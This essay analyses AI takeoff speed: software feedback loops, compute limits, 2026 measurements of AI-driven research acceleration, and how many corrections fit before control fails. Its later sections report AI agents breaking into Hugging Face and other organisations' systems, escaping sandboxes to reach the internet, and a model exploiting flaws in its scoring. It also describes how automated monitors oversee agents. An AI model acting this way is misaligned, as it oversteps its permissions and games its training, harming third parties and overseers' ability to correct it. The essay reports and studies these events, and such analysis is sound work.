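How fast a takeoff would go depends on which parts of AI development the AIs can speed up. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops: AIs could improve AI software, improve chip technology or help produce more chips. Each loop would produce more AI labour, which could go back into the same work. Only the software loop can run without waiting for factories.

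Takeoff will probably be slow if software improvements soon run out, because progress will then have to wait for chips. But if each software improvement keeps helping to produce the next, takeoff could be fast even with no new chips. People who disagree about how many months the window will last are therefore often disagreeing about whether software progress can sustain itself.

### When better software speeds up software research

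Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the software loop with an imaginary company that has one AI researcher. The AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the company's software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. But the easiest improvements have already been found, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, two AIs need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

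If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, which is impossible, so the pattern must break down at some point.

Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for a doubling grows less than twofold each time, and slows down if it grows more than twofold. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. They count an improvement as a doubling if it raises the AIs' research output as much as running twice as many copies would, so making AIs smarter counts as well as making them cheaper to run.

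If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, r determines how the length of each doubling changes:

1. Each doubling of total research produces r doublings of software. One software doubling therefore requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the research needed for a doubling grows by that same factor each time.
2. Once software has doubled, the AIs do twice as much research a month on the same chips.
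3. The time a doubling takes is the research needed divided by the research done each month.

length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

At r = 2, total research has to grow by a factor of 1.41 for software to double, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. At r = 0.5, total research has to grow fourfold, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

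The table applies the formula to ten doublings, which make software 1,024 times better. The starting speeds are illustrative.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes three months | Ten doublings if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 10 months |
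| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 13 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 256 years | 85 years |

Eth and Davidson guess that AI software has recently been doubling about four times a year, or once every three months. They use a doubling time of one month for the period just after AIs take over all the research, though they chose that figure mainly for illustration. A company that can train a leading model can also run a huge number of copies of it, which they expect to amount to millions of top researchers. Greenblatt describes a similar AI workforce, equivalent to 20,000 top researchers working 50 times as fast as people, which is as much thinking as a million people could do.

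Eth and Davidson allow that the AIs may start out weaker than that, perhaps needing thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million AIs would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency improvements to close this gap within months or a few years.

Even if r is below 1, progress can be quick for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson put that in the same range as a year of recent progress from software, chips and spending combined, and it would happen when AIs were already extremely capable. If r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, the first year brings about five years' worth of recent progress, and the second brings a year and a half's worth.

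Eth and Davidson also assume that ten AIs working for one month achieve as much as one AI working for ten months. In practice, researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for this would bring every row of the table closer to the row for r = 1, so the fastest takeoffs would be slower and the stalled ones would stall less sharply.

### How far the improvement could go

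A fixed set of chips can support only so much intelligence, so r must eventually fall. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first AIs that can do all AI research. They compare AI training with human learning. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, while the largest AI models of early 2025 took close to 10^26 operations to train. A training method as efficient as human learning would therefore need about a hundredth of the computing, a gain of between six and seven doublings in efficiency. The brain estimate is uncertain, but Eth and Davidson expect the first fully automated researchers to take far more than 10^26 operations to train, which would leave more room for improvement.

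The length of the window depends partly on when r falls. Suppose r is 2 for the first five doublings and then drops to 0.7. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take about ten months, instead of the 3.3 they would take if r stayed at 2, and the last five take up seven of those months. People would then have the most time with the most capable AIs, whereas they would have the least time with them if r stayed above 1 throughout.

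### What r is likely to be

Researchers can estimate r before AIs take over the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast total research grows. One study of algorithms of all kinds found that a typical class became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, although Eth and Davidson warn against putting much weight on this estimate.

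Most of their better estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI:

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, because most of the other programs either work very differently from today's AI or have estimates that measure a different kind of efficiency. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. If software research on fixed chips had the same r and the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take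 about five months at the central estimate, 25 months at the low end of the range and three months at the high end.

Eth and Davidson think these figures understate r for language models. Companies also improve a model after its main training, by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. That might as much as double r. AIs also gain abilities that measures of efficiency don't capture, which could plausibly double it again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is an r of about 1 to 4. That is lower than the roughly 5 to 7 Davidson found for computing hardware, although he may have overestimated those figures.

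The evidence is thin. Epoch's figure for image recognition measures the computation needed to train a model, whereas the software loop depends on how much research the AIs can do once trained. Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at similar rates, but they can't show that they will. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research, because the average researcher may have become better or worse.

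The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that earlier estimates give a substantial chance that r is above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But it argues that these estimates depend on weak data and inaccurate models of how research works, and concludes that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress on the question.

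A commenter thought it more useful to ask what stops AIs from doing the remaining research tasks. AIs may struggle to learn from small amounts of data, cope with unfamiliar situations or continue learning on the job. If any of these weaknesses persisted, people would have to keep doing part of the research, and the software loop would be incomplete. Progress could still speed up a great deal, because if AIs did 95% of the tasks, people could concentrate on the other 5% and give them about 20 times as much effort.

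### Whether scarce chips would stop a software takeoff

The main objection to a software-only takeoff is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Every estimate of r comes from years when researchers had growing computing power. Perhaps the extra computing produced much of the progress that the estimates attribute to the researchers. If so, millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

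Greenblatt thinks limited computing power for experiments is the most likely reason that automating AI research might barely speed it up. In an interview recorded in February 2025, he guessed that OpenAI was using about half its computing power for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for serving customers. He thought a company whose AIs did the research might use three-fifths for experiments, one-fifth to run the AI researchers and one-fifth for large training runs. That would give researchers only 20% more computing power for experiments, so nearly all of the acceleration would have to come from choosing experiments better and running ones that need less computing power.

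A small change to the formula makes the objection precise. Suppose that doubling the AIs' thinking on a fixed stock of chips multiplies the research they do by 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 1, the chips don't hold research back, and if a is 0, extra thinking achieves nothing. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r multiplied by a is more than 1. Epoch estimates that r is 1.4 for image recognition. With that value, progress speeds up if a is 0.8, because the product is 1.12, and slows down if a is 0.5, because the product is 0.7.

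Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If researchers learn to train a given model with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that size. If this happened with every doubling of software efficiency, the number of experiments would grow as fast as the amount of thinking, and a would effectively return to 1.

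That reply works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this may not be possible. Once the best models are enormous, researchers may learn little from experiments on small ones and may have to use their efficiency gains to run bigger experiments.

They give several reasons to think that AIs would find ways round the problem:

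- OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model accurately from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.
- With plenty of time to think, AIs could catch errors before an experiment started, stop it as soon as it had given an answer and study the results in more depth.
- They could concentrate on kinds of research that need little computing, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and tools.
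- They might abandon today's methods for an approach to AI that needs much less training, or none.

The GPT-4 example is less encouraging than it looks because OpenAI was predicting how a larger version of a design it already understood would perform. Finding out which of many new designs will work at a large scale is harder. A move away from training would also reverse the trend of recent decades, in which methods that use more computing have outperformed methods that depend on human insight. Eth and Davidson answer that this trend arose while computing power was growing much faster than the number of researchers. In a software-only takeoff, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while computing power stayed the same, so methods that use a lot of thought might work better.

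With chips fixed, they lower their estimate of r to about 0.5 to 2. That range leaves open whether a software-only takeoff would happen. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take 3.3 months if r were 2 and 85 years if r were 0.5.

Training time could also slow the loop. Developers may need months to train each new generation of AI, however quickly the AIs come up with ideas for it. Eth and Davidson think companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. Suppose a run takes three months and each generation's software is four times as efficient as the last. The company could use one doubling in efficiency to halve the length of the run and the other to improve the model. The runs would take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and so on, for a total of less than six months. But the models would improve only half as much per generation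 as they would if every run took three months.

This rules out some of the fastest takeoffs. If improvements had to wait for a three-month training run from the start, ten doublings could not take 3.3 months. Companies could avoid part of the wait by improving their existing AIs, for example with fine-tuning and better tools, but nobody knows how much progress that would bring.

### How much progress forecasters expect in a year

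MacAskill's best guess is that full automation of AI research would produce three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. Greenblatt's median guess in February 2025 was that algorithms would improve by a factor of 100,000 to a million in the year after full automation.

The two guesses partly overlap when both are converted to doublings. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that AI has recently gained about six doublings a year from software, chips and spending together. At that rate, MacAskill's three to five years of progress would be 18 to 30 doublings, and Greenblatt's five to six orders of magnitude are 17 to 20. The conversion is crude because the three sources may not measure progress in quite the same way. If recent progress had been half as fast as Eth and Davidson estimate, Greenblatt's figure would represent about six years of progress instead of three.

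In Eth and Davidson's model, a first doubling of one month and an r of 1.1 would give about 21 doublings in the first year, which is within or near both forecasts. The first ten would take nearly eight months. The forecasts can therefore come true with r only slightly above 1, without software research running away dramatically.

That also makes these estimates sensitive to the value of r. If r were 0.9 instead, with the same starting speed, the first year would bring about nine doublings instead of 21. Greenblatt's median estimate was that progress would become perhaps 20 times faster for a few months or years, but he thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would barely speed up. If progress stayed at its recent pace of about six doublings a year, ten doublings would take about 20 months.

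The takeoff's start date may also affect its speed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland brought forward their forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now expect AIs as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half sooner than before, mainly because AIs' programming abilities had improved faster than they expected.

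Eth and Davidson think an earlier start makes a software-only takeoff more likely, because researchers will have used up fewer of the possible improvements and r will have had less time to fall. MacAskill argues that the first doubling would take longer with scarcer chips. If r were higher, though, later doubling times would shrink faster.

People's reactions could also change the speed. Eth and Davidson suggest that the public might demand restrictions when progress seemed too fast and abandon them when it seemed too slow. Governments did something similar with Covid, imposing lockdowns as infections rose and lifting them as infections fell, which kept the spread of the disease roughly constant for long periods. AI progress might then continue at a steady rate even if r was not exactly 1. Governments could also deliberately aim for a steady rate.

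### What new chips add

Companies would probably keep buying chips during a takeoff. The table below illustrates a case where the first doubling of software would take a month on the chips available at the start. In the last column, the stock of chips also doubles every year, and the ten doublings include the gains from having more chips.

| r | Ten doublings with chips fixed | Ten doublings with chips doubling every year |
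|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months | 3.0 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 85 years | 3 years |

New chips make little difference if r is well above 1, because the takeoff is over before many arrive. If r is below 1, they make a very large difference, because software research that would have stalled keeps receiving more AI labour. The calculation treats chips only as a way to run more AI researchers. More chips would also allow more experiments, which would help most if experiments were the bottleneck.

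This matters for agreements meant to lengthen the window. An agreement to stop producing new chips could stretch a three-year takeoff to decades if r were 0.5, but would add about ten days if r were 2. To slow a software-only takeoff, governments would have to limit what companies do with the chips they already own. Eth and Davidson argue that rapid software progress would also weaken regulation that uses computing power to judge how dangerous an AI is. A company could build a far more capable AI without using more computing power, so regulators would need to track what companies were developing and test the AIs they used internally.

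### The window in months and in capability

The window opens when direct control fails, which may be later than when AIs take over AI research. Greenblatt said in 2025 that control could plausibly work during the early part of automated AI research if developers slowed the research somewhat, and perhaps even at full speed. He thought control might also work on AIs somewhat above human ability.

For comparison, suppose control fails when AIs take over the research and trustworthy successors arrive ten doublings later. Nobody knows how large the real gap is. In all three takeoffs below, the first doubling of software would take a month on the starting stock of chips.

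| Takeoff | Assumptions | Length of the window | Time spent on the last three doublings | Capability crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | r = 0.5, chips double every year | 36 months | 16 months | Ten doublings |
| Fast | r = 1, chips double every year | 7.5 months | 2 months | Ten doublings |
| Software-only | r = 2, chips fixed | 3.3 months | 6 days | Ten doublings |

The slow window lasts about 11 times as long as the software-only one, but the AIs improve by the same amount in both. A method of keeping AIs correctable that works at the start of the window must still work at the end, when the AIs' research output is about a thousand times greater. The slow window gives people 33 more months to find out whether it does.

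A software-only takeoff isn't necessarily the fastest. With r at 1.1 and no new chips, its window would last nearly eight months, slightly longer than the fast takeoff's window in the table. A takeoff with r = 2 is so difficult because each doubling takes less time than the last. People would have a month with the weakest AIs in the window but only six days for the last three doublings, when the AIs would be most dangerous.

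Better safeguards could narrow the gap. If control lasted through the first four doublings, only six would remain before trustworthy successors arrived. The window would then last about 29 months in the slow takeoff, four months in the fast one and 23 days in the software-only one. In the software-only takeoff, cutting the gap by four-tenths shortens the window by more than three-quarters, because the early doublings are the slow ones. The shorter window is an improvement because people keep direct control for longer and AI capability has less far to grow after that control ends.

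So far, the capability gap has been assumed to be the same size at every takeoff speed. That is reasonable if AIs become trustworthy at a particular level of ability, for instance because they can then solve the remaining alignment problems. If trustworthiness instead requires a certain amount of research, a faster takeoff could widen the gap.

Suppose that safety work always gets the same share of the AIs' labour, and that it succeeds once the total amount of AI research ever done has grown eightfold. Growing eightfold means doubling three times, so by the definition of r, software doubles 3 × r times while people wait. To compare takeoffs that start equally fast, suppose also that the AIs could initially repeat all past AI research in four months on a fixed stock of chips:

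| r | Length of the window | Capability crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 months | 1.5 doublings |
| 1 | 8 months | 3 doublings |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 6 doublings |

At r = 2, people have less than a quarter of the time they have at r = 0.5, and the AIs go through four times as many doublings before anyone can trust them. A developer could narrow the gap by giving safety work a larger share of the AIs' labour, but would lose some of its lead.

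## How fast AI is speeding up AI research so far

Whether the window lasts months or years depends on how much AIs speed up AI research, and on whether each gain leads to further ones. During 2026, AI companies published several measurements of their own research, and outsiders checked a few of them. Most count how much work AIs do, which is weaker evidence of a speedup than it looks, because AIs can take over a lot of work without making progress much faster.

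### How much of the work AIs do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to see what is happening inside AI companies. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without humans. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

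According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. There is also no standard method for comparing one developer with another.

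The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Suppose the 26% once took 26% of researchers' time, and Claude now does it instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make it 1.5 times as fast, people and AIs would also have to do the remaining work about 11% faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

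eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so one agent running around the clock would account for three workdays each day.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents still produced very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' effort.

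Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

Figures for code are even harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but that the real productivity gain is unclear. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

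Researchers' own impressions are not much better evidence. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, made them about four times as productive. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the framing was a problem, and METR's previous research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

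### Whether AIs can carry out a research project

AIs do best at research tasks with checkable answers. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AIs succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. But researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when an approach has failed.

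To test those skills, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

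The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and impressed the original authors with their literature reviews. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that the human experts found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work.

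The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues ran the test only five times, including two pilot runs. In a repeat of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures were probably not specific to one model. More capable models have appeared since.

If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers might also close the gap quickly by training agents on the reviewers' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether the reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might reject everything.

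They also don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research, as opposed to improving results on well-defined measures. If most progress comes from the second kind of work, AIs could speed up development greatly even if they still can't run projects like these. AIs may already be good at some individual research decisions. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

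### How much faster progress has become

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its overall research rose during 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

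In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR then examined Anthropic's internal data. By Mowshowitz's account, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR mainly measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

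METR compared the pace of progress with that of an earlier period, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for between half and all of the gain, then research is between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. So METR's central estimate is compatible with Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The publicly released models alone would not rule this out. Including the most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. The result surprised people at METR, who had not expected substantial acceleration, and it is well above the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

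METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

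Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out, and that the public depends almost entirely on the information companies choose to release.

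### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Progress could double in speed and then continue at the new pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, training chips or other outside inputs. They estimate how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for this to happen:

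1. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of ability, has been tripling each year. Research effort has also been tripling. If that relationship holds, r is about 1, so research effort must double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace steady.
2. By their estimate of how ECI scores rise with computing power, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
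3. Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has risen about 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, too little to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain even smaller.

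But 9% per point is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points made engineers 1.1 times as productive and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, then 4.5 points in the second half would have slightly more than doubled their productivity, just above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that the whole process of building a model improves tenfold each year. Substituting that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is less than the estimated gain. But research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold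 in six months. The evidence therefore leans against self-sustaining acceleration but does not rule it out.

Cunningham and colleagues think AIs may speed up progress on narrow, measurable tasks before they speed it up more broadly. An agent that is good at raising benchmark scores might still lack the judgement to find a major new method, which is roughly how Kirgis's agents failed. Shortages of chips for experiments could also weaken the feedback loop in which better AIs speed up AI research.

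METR's finding of a twofold speed-up does not show whether AI progress has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and can also be very fast without becoming self-amplifying. Several organisations that share improvements might together form a self-amplifying system even if none of them would alone, so a company that looked only at its own research could miss the change.

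### When the window might open and how quickly it might pass

None of these measurements shows when direct control will fail, but the most relevant figures are Anthropic's data on how it oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and sent about 50 cases to people.

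So people see very little of what the agents do, and control already depends mainly on automated monitors. The figures cannot show how many harmful actions the monitors missed, or whether the monitors would still work against much more capable agents.

Anthropic's index gives a rough idea of when control might fail, if that happens around the time AIs take over the research. Claude's share of work at the "leads" level rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. A straight line through the two measurements would reach 90% in late 2027, while the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, drawn through the same two points, would reach it around February 2027. People would still be supervising the work at 90%.

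Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI's target is a few months later. The failures Kirgis and colleagues found are a reason to expect a longer wait, because the last tasks people hand over may need the most judgement.

How long the window would last depends on the pace of progress when it opens. Ten doublings would take 20 months at the pace Eth and Davidson estimated for recent years, and 10 months at twice that pace. They would take about 15 months at the low end of METR's range and just under seven months at the high end.

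These figures all assume a steady pace and an illustrative gap of ten doublings. A self-sustaining acceleration would shorten the window. If the loop stayed as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, limits on new chips could lengthen it.

In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety research about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. Some safety research depends more on people's time than on chips, so its share of the total effort is probably higher. Even so, if keeping AIs trustworthy required as much effort as making them more capable, as Greenblatt thinks possible, Anthropic would have to increase that share several times over.

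Slowing work on a single model may also gain little time. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of security concerns, and the number of chips devoted to experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved computing to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

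## How many corrections fit in the window, and whether failures show in time

The value of a longer window depends partly on how many mistakes people can find and fix before it closes. To correct a failure, a developer has to notice it, work out the cause, change something and check that the change worked. Bowman's cycle of audits and retraining follows the same pattern. If each round has to finish before the next can build on it, then:

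number of corrections = length of the window ÷ time per correction

Nobody can measure the window yet, but OpenAI and Anthropic both had to correct serious failures in 2026, and they published many of the dates.

### How long a correction took in 2026

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of suspicious activity to 19 July. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to test and strengthen its research systems and to monitor more of its agents' work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August,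 according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That was 46 days after the break-in ended.

Noticing the failure took six of those days, and diagnosing and fixing it took the other 40. Some research restarted sooner, so the company may have needed fewer than 46 days. However, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, in May. The correction took at least 109 days if counted from then.

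OpenAI's next correction was faster. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI restarted training of its most capable models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to need more pauses as AI develops.

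Much of this work repaired the barriers around the AIs, and barriers are a form of direct control. Once direct control has failed, a correction has to change the AI itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two corrections of this kind. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to exploit flaws in its scoring. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and continued from an earlier version of the model. By April, faulty training tasks were accumulating faster than staff could review them, so Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

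Anthropic took much longer to notice some other failures. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a letter that the earliest, from April, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The review covered roughly 141,000 records of the models' work but missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic discovered in August, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

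Developers can find failures sooner when they know what to look for. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. That hour is much shorter than three months, but it applies only to failures the monitors recognise. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

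### Dividing the window

The table divides four possible windows by the correction times from 2026. The windows of 3.3 and 36 months come from the software-only and slow takeoffs in the earlier illustration. A number below one means the window would close before the developer finished one correction.

| Time per correction | One month | 3.3 months | One year | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's September pause) | 2.7 | 9 | 33 | 100 |
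| 46 days (July break-in to restart) | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8 | 24 |
| 109 days (the same failure, counted from May) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Seven months (time to notice the January incident) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5 |

If each correction took 46 days, a developer could make about eight in a year and none in a month. At 11 days each, 33 would fit in a year, but developers probably could not change an AI's aims as quickly as OpenAI repaired its software. The bottom row overstates how many corrections would fit because it counts only the time Anthropic took to notice the problem.

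The division also assumes that corrections happen one after another. Developers can fix many faults at once, as Anthropic did during its April freeze, so the table may understate how many they could repair. The table is a better guide to how many times they could learn from one fix before attempting the next.

Working on several faults at once would not help with failures that appear late. If a correction takes 109 days, developers with a one-year window can correct only the failures that appear in the first 256 days. In the 3.3-month window, they cannot correct any. In the software-only takeoff, the last three doublings of software took six days altogether. Even the 11-day correction would be too slow for a failure that first appeared during those doublings, when the AIs would be most capable.

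AI also keeps improving while developers work on a fix, unless they stop it. If AI makes three to five years of progress in a single year, as MacAskill guesses, then during a 46-day correction it would advance as much as it now does in 4.5 to 7.6 months. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. By 1 September, about seven months later, it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A change of that size could happen during a single correction.

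The acceleration so far is smaller. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts METR's estimate for Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier pace. At that rate, 46 days produce as much progress as just under three months did before.

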